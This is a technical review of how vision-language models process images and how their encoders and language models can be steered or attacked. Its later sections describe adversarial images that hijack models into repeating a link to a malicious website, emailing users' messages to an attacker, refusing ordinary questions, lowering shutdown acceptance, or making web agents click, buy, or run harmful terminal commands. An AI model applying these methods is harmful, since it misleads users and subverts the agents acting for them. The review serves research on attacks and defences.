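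Models can also give the same answer when the visual evidence changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic visual illusions so that the correct answer was different, but many models did not change their response. The paper attributes this partly to memorized patterns and the language model's prior expectations. An encoder edit that contradicts a strong expectation will probably have less effect than one that fits it.

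Models also recall facts about an entity less well from an image than from its name. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey et al.) found that having to rely on an image halves a model's ability to recall these facts. Editing a famous building into the encoder's output may therefore get the building mentioned, but the model will probably make fewer correct statements about the building's history than if the user had typed its name.

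Some of the unused information can be recovered without training. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) masked attention to concentrate it on the image regions that deeper layers had picked out as evidence. This improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. The intervention acts on attention inside the language model, so someone who can edit only the encoder can't use it.

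Language models can also make up for weak visual vectors. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) switched off parts of self-attention in three CLIP-based models, so the visual vectors carried less information about the surrounding parts of the image. The language model largely recovered the lost performance. This helps users when an image is poor, but it makes it harder to suppress a concept by editing the encoder.

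### When visual tokens come to resemble text

Features for refusal or abstention are known from text, and they would be easier to target with encoder edits if visual tokens used the same directions as words. Evidence on when they do is mixed. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a frozen CLIP to a frozen Gemma-2-2B with a single linear projector. Because the language model was frozen, SAEs trained on its text activations still described its features, and they applied these SAEs to the visual tokens.

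In the early layers, these SAEs reconstructed the visual tokens poorly, needed many features, and activated features whose descriptions rarely matched the picture. All three measures settled around layer 18 of 26. By that point, the language model may already have extracted the image information it uses. In LLaVA-NeXT, *Line of Sight* set all image-token vectors to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers ruined the model's descriptions of the image, but doing it after layer 12 hardly affected their coherence. A coherent description can still be wrong, so the test doesn't prove that later layers ignore the image tokens. But steering those tokens also became less effective in deeper layers, which likewise suggests that these layers depend on them less.

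More recent work finds a resemblance much earlier. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared visual tokens with the internal vectors of words in about three million captions. It counted a visual token as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that at least one of its five closest matches fitted the image. Across 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of visual tokens met this criterion. The figure was 24% with an older method that compares visual tokens with the model's output vocabulary.

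In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took Gemma 3's vector for a concept such as "Jupiter" from its text description and computed an image whose vector matched it. When they matched the vectors at layer 1, more than half of the images had recognizable features of the animals, activities or seasons they were meant to show.

The two studies may disagree because they make different comparisons. Venhoff and colleagues compared visual tokens with text features from the same layer. Krojer and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, and found that visual tokens at the input were closest to word representations from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16, and then changed little. If visual tokens start out in a form that words reach only in the middle layers, they would match same-layer text poorly in the early layers and better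 in the middle ones, even without changing much themselves. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the matches affect the model's answers.

A vector made from words may not steer the model even if it resembles one made from images. In *Line of Sight*, vectors made from the words for two ImageNet classes, such as "pizza" minus "hay", steered LLaVA-NeXT no better than random vectors when added to the image tokens. Vectors made from pictures of the two classes worked well. One of these made the model describe a photograph of hay bales on a farm as a picnic with pizza.

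### Editing image positions or text positions

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) had more success with vectors made from text. They also compared adding them at image positions with adding them at text positions. Both edits take place inside the language model, so this compares encoder-side and language-side steering only indirectly.

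The vector for a concept such as counting is the average vector of the relevant words in sentences that express the concept, minus the average vector of the other words. This vector was added to three models as they answered CV-Bench questions about spatial relations and counting. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Task | No steering | Text positions | Image positions | Both |
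|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | Relations | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Relations | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | Relations | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Counting | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Counting | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | Counting | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |

For spatial relations, steering at text positions worked better than steering at image positions in all three models. For counting, image positions were slightly better, but the scores are consistent with 150 questions per task, where a single question changes the score by 0.7 points. The result for relations makes sense if the visual tokens already encode where things are and the models have difficulty using that information, as Fu and colleagues found for other tasks.

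An encoder edit would probably do no better here than the edits at image positions. Its effect has to pass through the projector, and in the PaliGemma2 models, the image positions inside the language model also receive information from the question, while the encoder receives none. But an encoder edit acts before the language model's first layer, and in *Line of Sight*, edits at earlier layers had more effect.

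### Steering abstention inside the language model

Researchers who want to change a multimodal model's behaviour usually edit the language model at a point where it has processed both the image and the question. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dr. No* to make LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B abstain when a question has no supported answer. They note that earlier work had used a single direction inside a language model to induce or remove refusals of harmful requests, and they treat abstention as a related but separate behaviour.

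To find features, they wrote multiple-choice questions about photographs, with "Unanswerable" as one option. They made some questions unanswerable by pairing them with the wrong picture, asking about absent objects, adding false assumptions or deleting the correct option. They then compared SAE activations at the final position before the answer when the model rightly abstained with those when it answered correctly. The best single feature, at layer 24, separated the two groups almost perfectly.

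Steering adds the directions of three abstention features and subtracts those of three features for committing to an answer. Its strength depends on how active the abstention features already are, so it has little effect on answerable questions. An encoder edit can't be adjusted this way, because that activity appears only after the language model has read the question.

The first two columns of results below are for UNK-VQA, a test with answerable and unanswerable questions. The other three are for MM-UPD, where each question has a solvable and an unsolvable version and the model must handle both correctly. The "uncertainty" row shows a method that rejects answers when the model's word probabilities are too spread out. "Dense steering" uses ordinary activation differences, without an SAE. All figures are percentages.

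| Method | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, abstained | Correct option missing | Options don't fit question | Question doesn't fit image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 33.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1 | 93.8 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Uncertainty | 29.0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Dense steering | 33.1 | 45.2 | 25.9 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |

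Steering raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 17 points but lost 6 points on answerable ones. This tradeoff is slightly better than that of rejecting uncertain answers, and dense steering did almost as well. On MM-UPD, Dr. No did best only when the question didn't fit the image. Both the plain instruction and the uncertainty method beat it on the other two kinds of problem.

The instruction had by far the largest effect on UNK-VQA, where the model abstained on 94% of unanswerable questions but also stopped answering most of the answerable ones. A sentence of text is therefore enough to make a model abstain, but getting it to abstain at the right times is hard even with access to the language model's internal vectors.

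Hasanov and colleagues also describe CLIP-UP, which uses CLIP to improve abstention. It measures how well the image and question fit together and feeds the result into a frozen vision-language model through extra trained components. CLIP's text encoder makes this possible by supplying information about the question, which the vision encoder lacks.

### When an edit reaches only one of several inputs

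When Du and colleagues tested models with recoloured photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B followed the visual tokens at the start of the language model (the main input), while the original DeepStack model followed the features added at later layers (the later inputs). The Qwen3-VL pattern held in all five sizes tested and in two Cosmos3 models derived from Qwen3-VL. IBM's Granite Vision leaned toward the later inputs, but less strongly than DeepStack.

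They also tested which input each model can do without by setting one or both inputs to zero on 1,000 new images with questions about object attributes. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Main input | Later inputs | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Granite Vision | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Image | 72.5 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| Image | Zero | 72.2 | 71.9 | 51.6 | 77.9 |
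| Zero | Image | 54.5 | 67.6 | 11.7 | 76.1 |
| Zero | Zero | 31.6 | 43.2 | 1.0 | 11.5 |

Granite depends less on its main input than its 11.7% accuracy with that input set to zeros suggests. When Du and colleagues instead replaced the input with its average over other images, accuracy was 69.8%.

An edit to the encoder's last layer, which supplies Qwen3-VL's main input, can probably change the colour the model reports, even though the later inputs still show the original. But Du and colleagues inserted features from a real recoloured photograph, and turning up one SAE feature may produce a less convincing change. The main input seems even more important for text in documents. When Du and colleagues lowered the resolution of both the main and later inputs, scores on document questions fell by 46 to 52 points, and restoring only the later inputs recovered at most 3 points.

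Removing something from the last layer is less reliable than replacing it. With the main input set to zero, the later inputs alone raised accuracy over the no-image baseline by 23 points in the 8B model and 24 points in the 32B model. An edit that deletes a truck from the last layer leaves a similar gap, but the later inputs still contain the truck. This fits the low suppression rate that Zhao and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL-4B. A very strong edit could have the same problem if it damages the main input, since in some tests the later inputs gained influence when the main image was degraded.

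The size of this effect depends on the model as well as the property. When Du and colleagues blurred striped shapes in both inputs, the 8B and 32B models each lost 50 points of accuracy. Restoring the later inputs recovered 48 points in the 32B model and 8 in the 8B model.

The original DeepStack model instead takes all its image inputs from the same CLIP layer and passes them through the same projector. The main input shows the whole picture, and the later ones show it at higher resolution. An edit at that layer therefore reaches all the inputs if it is applied to every view. An edit applied only to the main input's view will probably change few answers, because this model relies mostly on the later inputs.

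## Changing the encoder's output by altering the image

In models such as Qwen3-VL, an edit to one encoder layer can miss image information that reaches the language model from other layers. Altering the picture avoids this problem because the encoder computes all its vectors from the same pixels. But someone who alters the picture controls only the pixels and can't set a vector to a chosen value.

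### How small pixel changes add up

Suppose someone wants to raise the activation a of LLaVA's "bathroom" feature in one patch of a photograph x. With access to the vectors, they could simply clamp it. To do it through the picture, they need the activation's gradient, with one rate of change gᵢ for each of the 338,688 colour values. For a small change δ to the picture,

a(x + δ) ≈ a(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

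If no colour value may change by more than ε, the best choice is to move each one by ε in whichever direction raises the activation. The total increase is ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|.

Say colour values run from 0 to 1 and every gᵢ is either 0.001 or −0.001, so no single value has much effect on the feature. With ε = 16/255, or about 0.063, the total rise is still 0.063 × 0.001 × 338,688, or about 21. Random noise of the same size would typically change the activation by only about 0.04, because the pixels' effects would mostly cancel out. The approximation holds only for very small changes, so attackers take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

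The pixels that raise this feature also change other features and other patches. Suppose a small encoder has two input pixels and three outputs, and changing the pixels by p and q changes the outputs by 2p, q and p + q. An internal edit could add 1 to the first output and leave the other two alone, but no change to the pixels can do this. Keeping the second output fixed requires q = 0, and keeping the third fixed then requires p = 0, which leaves the first output unchanged too. With a budget of 0.1, the first output can rise by at most 0.2, and at least one of the others must also change.

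LLaVA's encoder has more outputs than inputs, so small pixel changes to a given photograph can move the encoder's vectors in at most 57% of the independent directions available to an internal edit. The pixel budget also limits how far the vectors move. At 4/255, each colour value in an ordinary image file has at most nine possible settings. Pach and colleagues probably produced vectors that no picture could match when they clamped a feature to 100 in every patch. An attacker could more realistically aim to approach the vectors of another picture.

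### Two objectives that need only the encoder

With f(x) again standing for the encoder's output for a picture x, a targeted encoder-only attack with target picture z makes this distance as small as the budget allows:

‖f(x + δ) − f(z)‖²

An untargeted attack makes the distance from the original as large as possible:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

The second distance and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0, so the attack has to start from a small amount of random noise. In both cases, if a colour value has moved by more than ε, a clipping step returns it to the edge of its allowed range.

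Neither objective contains any text, so an attacker who wants the model to write "ambulance" has to supply a picture of an ambulance. Both objectives also weight every number in the patch vectors equally, although some affect the language model's output far more than others. An altered image can therefore come fairly close to the target's vectors and still lack whatever makes the model write "ambulance". The untargeted attack avoids this problem because almost any large change will spoil the description.

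### Results on four models

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, used these two objectives on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the targeted attack, they paired each photograph with a random second one, so a typical task was to turn a dog in a meadow into a bedside lamp. Each attack took 50 steps. The model under attack then described the altered image in one sentence, and a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, compared that sentence with a description of the original or the target. These are the average success rates over four runs, in per cent:

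| Model | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Altering the image made the description wrong at least 93% of the time in every model, but it produced a description chosen in advance less than half the time, even in the most vulnerable model. In one case where it did, Granite-Vision called a military tank an ambulance.

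Quadrupling the budget substantially raised the targeted attack's success rate only for Qwen. For the other three models, something other than the budget must be the main obstacle. Fifty steps may be too few, or closeness in squared distance may be a poor predictor of what the language model will write. Measuring how close the altered images came to their targets would help distinguish these explanations.

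Zini and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible to humans, but they report no test with people. Their colour values run from 0 to 1, so budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 are about 13/255, 26/255 and 51/255 on the usual scale. Most work on adversarial images uses budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. A change of 13/255 may well escape notice in a busy photograph. A change of 51/255 can turn a mid-grey value of 128 into anything from 77 to 179, which normally shows up as coloured grain, especially on plain areas such as sky. The claim of imperceptibility is therefore plausible only at 0.05. This matters most for Qwen, because its targeted success at that budget was below 10%.

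The judge is another weak point. It decides whether two sentences describe the same main idea, object or action. Zini and colleagues don't compare its decisions with human ones, and they give no scores for unaltered images or images with random noise of the same size. A small judge might treat "a dog runs across a field" and "a brown animal in tall grass" as different, which would count as a successful untargeted attack. Rates near 100% probably reflect real damage, but the noise baseline would show how much of each rate comes from the attack.

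The missing baseline for the targeted attack matters most for Phi-3.5. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so two random photographs both show dogs about 1.4% of the time, and a judge could easily accept two descriptions of dogs as equivalent. Unaltered photographs could therefore score roughly the same as Phi's 1.6% to 2.0%, in which case the targeted attack may not have worked on this model at all.

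Some evidence suggests that Phi-3.5 is not robust, although Zini and colleagues call it highly robust and suggest studying its architecture. The untargeted attack succeeded on Phi in at least 93% of cases, so small pixel changes clearly affect its language model. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, computed images using the whole of the closely related Phi-3-Vision model to make it choose a particular item on a web page. These images succeeded 92.3% of the time on Phi-3 and, unchanged, 88.3% of the time on Phi-3.5.

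More likely, this attack missed part of the input to Phi's language model. Phi-3.5 splits a picture into several crops, and an attack that matches the target in only one of them would leave the others showing the original. Zini and colleagues had to adapt their code to each model because models expose their encoders' vectors in different ways, so the code for Phi could have missed some of the crops.

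The encoder-only method takes little computation. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the weights in these four models, and an attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B took about 100 seconds on one high-end processor. When Zini and colleagues instead computed gradients through the whole of Qwen, they had no success after more than 20 minutes. Their failure shows that such end-to-end attacks are harder to run, but the language model's gradients can still be useful, since other researchers have made these attacks work on this model family.

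### What the language model's gradients add

An end-to-end attack starts from a target text y instead of a target picture. It looks for the change δ that makes the model most likely to write that text, word by word, for a set of questions q:

L(δ) = −Σ_q Σₙ log P(yₙ | x + δ, q, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

To minimise L, the attacker computes the gradient of the text's probability with respect to the pixels, backpropagating through the language model, the projector and the encoder. The weights stay fixed, and the resulting image still acts only by changing the encoder's output.

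Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Image Hijacks*, using a version of LLaVA that combines CLIP ViT-L/14 with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They wanted the model to answer every user with the same sentence directing them to a malicious website. They computed the image on 52,000 ordinary instructions and tested it on 1,000 others, counting only exact copies of the sentence as successes. The success rate was 0% when pixel changes were limited to 2/255, 94% at 4/255 and 99% at 8/255. It was 95% when they changed only a fixed square of 60 × 60 pixels, about 7% of the picture, without limiting the changes inside it. In 90% of cases, a different image at 16/255 made the model copy the user's message into a command that would email it to the attacker. End-to-end attacks can also weaken a model's safety training.

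Bailey and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for all four of their attacks, but the attacks needed very different amounts of change to the image. The hardest attack made the model answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. No single sentence expresses this belief, so they optimized the image to reproduce the word probabilities that the model gave when they told it in the prompt that the tower had moved. On 20 test questions, the image succeeded 85% of the time with no limit on pixel changes, 40% when each pixel could change by at most 32/255, and 5% at 8/255. Some answers went beyond the wording of the prompt. For example, the model named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower. Making a model answer consistently from a false belief seems to require much larger changes to the image than making it output a fixed sentence.

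They also tried informally to get this effect without the language model's gradients, by moving the image's vectors toward those of the written instruction. Like an earlier group, they couldn't get close enough to affect the answers, because images and text occupy different regions of the vector space. An attacker with only the encoder can make an image imitate another picture, but there is no picture of an instruction whose vectors could serve as the target. With the language model's gradients, the attacker can specify the words they want and find whichever vectors produce them.

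Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later extended this to other open models in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*. They tried to make LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL produce ten chosen sentences, using ten images and five prompts, and succeeded about 90% of the time on average. Four of the five figures for Phi-3 are identical to those for DeepSeek-VL, which may be a copying error, but Phi-3 was just as vulnerable in their other tests. A standard attack failed on LLaVA, and success required a better way of choosing the attack's steps. Longer target texts were harder to produce.

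Wang and colleagues also made the models deny that an object was in a photograph. At 4/255, this worked in at least 98.9% of 518 cases. This is a higher rate than SAUCE reached in LLaVA by weakening features, but SAUCE's edit applies to any picture, while an attacker has to compute an adversarial image for each photograph. In another test, Wang and colleagues made the models refuse ordinary questions. At 4/255, between 88% and 97% of these attacks succeeded. Nobody has yet produced refusal with a feature edit in the encoder.

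These images can stop working when the user asks a different question. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed each image for one question, then tested it with that question, reworded versions of it and unrelated questions. The budget was 16/255, and the reply had to match the target exactly. "Standard" is an attack that uses only the target text, and the figures are percentages.

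| Model | Attack | Same question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Standard | 69.2 | 52.0 | 23.8 |
| | Attention Hijacking | 98.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | Standard | 92.8 | 34.1 | 3.5 |
| | Attention Hijacking | 97.8 | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Standard | 26.8 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| | Attention Hijacking | 88.0 | 79.0 | 66.2 |

When a standard image still worked with a new question, the words of the reply attended more to the image tokens than to the text tokens in some middle layers, but this pattern no longer held when the image failed. The new method therefore adds a second objective that favours images producing this pattern. This objective raises ρ, the image's share of what a head passes on in the attention formula from the previous section.

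Removing the second objective is a good test of this explanation. On InternVL-2.5, success with unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 14.0% for one target reply, while success with the original question stayed at 100%. The attention pattern therefore seems to help cause the image's success with other questions, not just accompany it. An encoder-only attack can't optimize for this pattern, because the attention weights exist only inside the language model. The pattern is also less necessary for such an attack, since the encoder's vectors are the same whatever the user asks.

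### Images that imitate a steering vector

Forcing a model to give a fixed reply is a crude form of control. In *VISOR*, Phute and Balakrishnan (2025) aimed to shift a model's general tendencies by using an image to reproduce the effect of a steering vector inside the language model. Making such an image requires access to the whole model, but anyone who can submit an image can then use it.

The experiments tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B for three tendencies: refusing requests, going along with threats to the system itself (such as a command to shut down), and agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Each test question has two possible answers, one of which shows the tendency. The score is the probability of that answer as a percentage of the two answers' combined probability, so 50 means no preference.

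| Tendency | Model | No steering | Raised by vector | Raised by image | Lowered by vector | Lowered by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | LLaVA | 64.3 | 93.4 | 83.1 | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| | Idefics2 | 52.0 | 81.7 | 94.0 | 30.0 | 23.1 |
| Accepting shutdown | LLaVA | 52.3 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 41.0 | 37.2 |
| | Idefics2 | 45.6 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| Agreeing | LLaVA | 69.1 | 72.6 | 69.8 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
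| | Idefics2 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 36.7 | 39.4 |

For shutdown and agreement, the images' range differed from the vectors' by less than 3 points in each case. For refusal, the image's range was narrower than the vector's in LLaVA and wider in Idefics2. Accuracy on 14,000 unrelated exam questions fell by at most 0.1 points. The scores come from comparing two prepared answers, so they don't measure what the models would write on their own. The test for agreement also has only 50 questions.

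In the follow-up paper, *VISOR++*, Balakrishnan and Phute (2025) give the budget as 255/255. Every pixel could therefore take any value, so these pictures aren't slightly altered photographs. They also made single images that steer both models at once. These worked almost as well for refusal, but lowered agreement only to 62.3 in LLaVA and 58.1 in Idefics2. Idefics2 gives its language model just 64 visual tokens, compared with LLaVA's 576, so reducing the number of tokens doesn't by itself prevent this kind of control.

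These images reach LLaVA's language model only through the encoder and projector, so the results also show that those two components can produce visual tokens that change how the model behaves. Copying the encoder's vectors for such an image into a run on any other picture should have the same effect. But so far, researchers have found these vectors only by using the language model's gradients.

### When the text drives actions

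A wrong caption does more harm when a program acts on it. An agent lets a language model carry out tasks, for example by clicking on web pages, and some agents first use a separate captioning model to turn pictures into text. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studied such agents on copies of a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. The attacker is another user of the site, such as a seller, who can change one product picture by up to 16/256. That picture takes up less than 5% of the pixels on the page. The attacker's goals included getting the agent to misreport a price or put the seller's product in the shopping cart.

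They drew each agent as a graph, with components as nodes and the information passing between them as edges. An edge's weight is the share of runs in which its content would lead the next component to the attacker's goal if that component obeyed perfectly. For example, if 80% of captions carry the attacker's message and the model that chooses actions obeys half of those, the edge into that model has a weight of 0.8 and the edge out of it has a weight of 0.4.

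In the main test, the attacker knew the captioning model's weights and used them to compute the altered image. GPT-4o chose the actions and was not attacked directly. The attacker's text appeared in 92% of the captions, but GPT-4o pursued the attacker's goal in only 31% of the runs, so about two-thirds of the false captions failed to redirect it. The attack succeeded more often against the older GPT-4V, in 67% of runs. Wu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources.

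Adding a component to check the agent's work can make the attack less or more likely to succeed. One version of the agent had an evaluator that judged whether the task was complete and could ask for a second attempt. Another had a value function that scored several possible actions before the agent chose one. Both components also read captions, so false captions can mislead them too. Without either component, the attack succeeded 31% of the time. The table shows its success rates with these components, in per cent.

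| Components that received false captions | With evaluator | With value function |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model that chooses actions | 25 | 26 |
| Only the added component | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 36 | 38 |

A checker therefore makes the agent less safe if it receives the same false caption as the model it checks. Instructing GPT-4o to trust the screenshot over the text did not help, and rewording the untrusted text lowered the attack's success rate only to 27.5%. The rate fell almost to zero when GPT-4o captioned each picture itself and replaced any caption that disagreed with its own. But this takes an extra call for every picture, and 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. GPT-4o's own captions can also be manipulated, since images computed using several public CLIP encoders caused it to include the attacker's message in 38% of its captions.

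A false description of a product also doesn't guarantee a click on it. Web agents often number the items on a page and have the model answer with a number, and an item's number changes when the page loads in a different order. Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the browser made the intended click. By this measure, their adaptation of Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded in 8.9% to 15.6% of cases across four kinds of agent. Their own attack averaged 91.9% at 16/255. They computed each image using many arrangements of the page and targeted only the part of the reply that the agent's software turns into a click.

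Controlling clicks this way requires the weights of the whole model and the agent's code. The gap between the two attacks may also be somewhat exaggerated, because two of the agents had no captioning model and Han and colleagues had to aim the older attack at the model's written reasoning instead. The high success rate held up under most of the changes they tried. Success fell by 2 to 8 points on arrangements of the page that were not used to compute the image. With one of the agents, the attack steered 90.0% of single clicks, and 86.9% of complete runs ended in the purchase, booking or choice that the attacker wanted. The six models tested date from 2023 to 2025, and all have open weights.

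Newer agents that control a whole computer have proved harder to hijack completely. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed a visible patch of 700 × 500 pixels on a web page to try to make agents type harmful commands into a terminal, such as one that deletes a folder. They computed a separate patch for each of five open models, including two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with a budget of about 32/255. The models produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of cases, the agents' software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the files or services on the computer changed as intended in 20.3%. In some of these successful attacks, the agent then went on with the user's original task. Measuring only the text would have overstated the attack's success about fourfold.

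## Whether an edit or attack works on another model

Most of the attacks described above required the weights of the model under attack, or at least of its encoder, and outsiders don't have those for a closed model. An edit or attack that also worked on other models would avoid this problem, and someone who had found a good "bathroom" feature in LLaVA wouldn't have to start over with each new model. Whether it works on a second model depends mainly on how much that model shares with the first. Reuse is easiest when the two models have the same frozen encoder and different language models, harder when the second model's encoder has had further training, and harder still when the encoders are unrelated. With a closed model, outsiders don't even know what the encoder is.

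### The same encoder with another language model

The 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 use the same frozen CLIP, so a picture produces the same patch vectors in both. Li and colleagues tested whether SAUCE, their method for suppressing concepts, works on other models. They trained the SAE on the 7B model's encoder, then used it to suppress objects and sports in the 13B model and in LLaVA-1.6-7B. All figures are percentages.

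| Model | Left out of description | Denied when asked | Same group kept | Other groups kept | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.3 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 90.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 84.3 | 89.0 | 91.5 | 88.2 | 91.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 59.0 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 48.9 | 40.7 |

Suppression in the 13B model was within 3 points of the original, although its projector and language model are different. The largest loss was 5.5 points, in recognizing concepts from other groups.

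An altered image also gives two models with the same encoder the same vectors, but their language models may use them differently. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats transfer as two separate conditions. The altered image has to change the second model's encoder output, which a shared encoder guarantees, and that change still has to get through the projector and the language model and alter the text.

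They also compared the 20% of image patches that CLIP ViT-L/14 attends to most with the 20% that LLaVA attends to most while writing. The two sets had an intersection over union of 0.112. Two random sets of that size would score 0.111, so CLIP's attention is almost useless for predicting which patches LLaVA will use.

### The same encoder after further training

LLaVA-1.6 also starts from CLIP ViT-L/14, as *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) notes, but the SAE from LLaVA-1.5 badly damaged it. Its MME score was 40.7%, and it recognized only about half of the concepts it was supposed to keep. Because the damage was so general, some of the apparent suppression probably comes from descriptions that were wrong about everything.

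Li and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.6 processes images with four times as many pixels. Their test can't separate the effect of resolution from that of any further training of the encoder, and it includes no result for LLaVA-1.6 without the SAE. Still, it shows that two models listed as using the same encoder can need different SAEs. Running the SAE in the new model without changing any features would reveal the problem before any attempt at steering.

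The clearest evidence on whether an attack still works after further training comes from language models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets for up to 800 steps, saving a copy every 200 steps, which gave them 13 models including the original. They then trained soft prompts (80 vectors placed before the text), each to make one of these models comply with harmful requests. Many worked as well on the other models as on the one they were trained on.

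The copies still used nearly the same directions. For the same text, the average cosine similarity between the internal vectors of any two copies was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. But 800 steps is light training, and Qwen3-VL's encoder had far more after starting as SigLIP 2, so its directions may have moved much further. Anyone with both sets of weights could check this by running the same pictures through both encoders and comparing the vectors.

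### One function, two sets of directions

With unrelated encoders, the directions have no reason to match at all. Gupta and colleagues show why this matters by comparing two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns an input x into a hidden vector φ(x) and gets its output by multiplying that vector by fixed weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Suppose w is (2, 1) and a picture gives the hidden vector (3, 1). The output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The second network is the same except that its hidden layer is rotated by 90 degrees, which turns any vector (a, b) into (−b, a). Its hidden vector for the picture is (−1, 3), its weights are (−1, 2), and its output is 1 + 6 = 7. The two networks give the same output for every picture.

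Now suppose someone alters the picture so that the first network's hidden vector becomes (4, 1) and its output rises to 9. The second network's hidden vector becomes (−1, 4), and its output is also 9. Because the change was made to the picture, each network encoded it along its own directions.

Adding (1, 0) directly to the hidden vector again raises the first network's output by 2, to 9. In the second network, the same addition gives (0, 3) and lowers the output by 1, to 6. Getting the original effect in the second network requires rotating the edit as well. Adding the rotated edit, (0, 1), gives (−1, 4) and an output of 9.

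In general, if Q is the matrix that turns the second network's hidden vectors back into the first network's, adding δ changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. Gupta and colleagues work out what happens when Q is a random rotation (possibly with a reflection) and δ is the most effective edit of its length for the first network. Half the time, the edit moves the second output in the wrong direction. With H numbers in the hidden vector, the average size of the second effect relative to the first is approximately

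√(2 / πH)

This is about 2.5% for CLIP's patch vectors, which have 1,024 numbers each. By their bound, the chance of keeping a tenth or more of the effect, in either direction, is at most 1.2%.

Two real encoders differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The proof that changes to the input transfer perfectly also assumes that the networks compute the same function on every possible input, including altered ones, but real models do so only approximately.

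### Tests on real networks

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. They computed changes that made the classifiers mistake 20 pictures of one class for another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well or slightly less well on classifiers not used to compute them. Changes to the hidden vectors worked on the original classifier but mostly failed on the others. Some changes at the first layer did transfer, perhaps because the classifiers differ little that early in the network. Allowing larger changes or computing them on up to seven classifiers at once did not help the hidden-vector changes transfer.

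Soft prompts trained on one language model also hardly ever worked on another. The tests used eight independently developed models, grouped by the size of their internal vectors so that a soft prompt from one would fit another. Training was unstable even on the original model, which limits what we can conclude from the failures.

In this test, Gupta and colleagues calculated centered kernel alignment (CKA) as well as cosine similarity. CKA compares how a set of vectors is arranged and doesn't change when all of them are rotated together. Some pairs of unrelated language models scored as high as 0.99, about the same as the fine-tuned copies, and the two networks in the example above would score a perfect 1. So unlike a high cosine similarity, a high CKA score is no reason to expect a steering vector to transfer.

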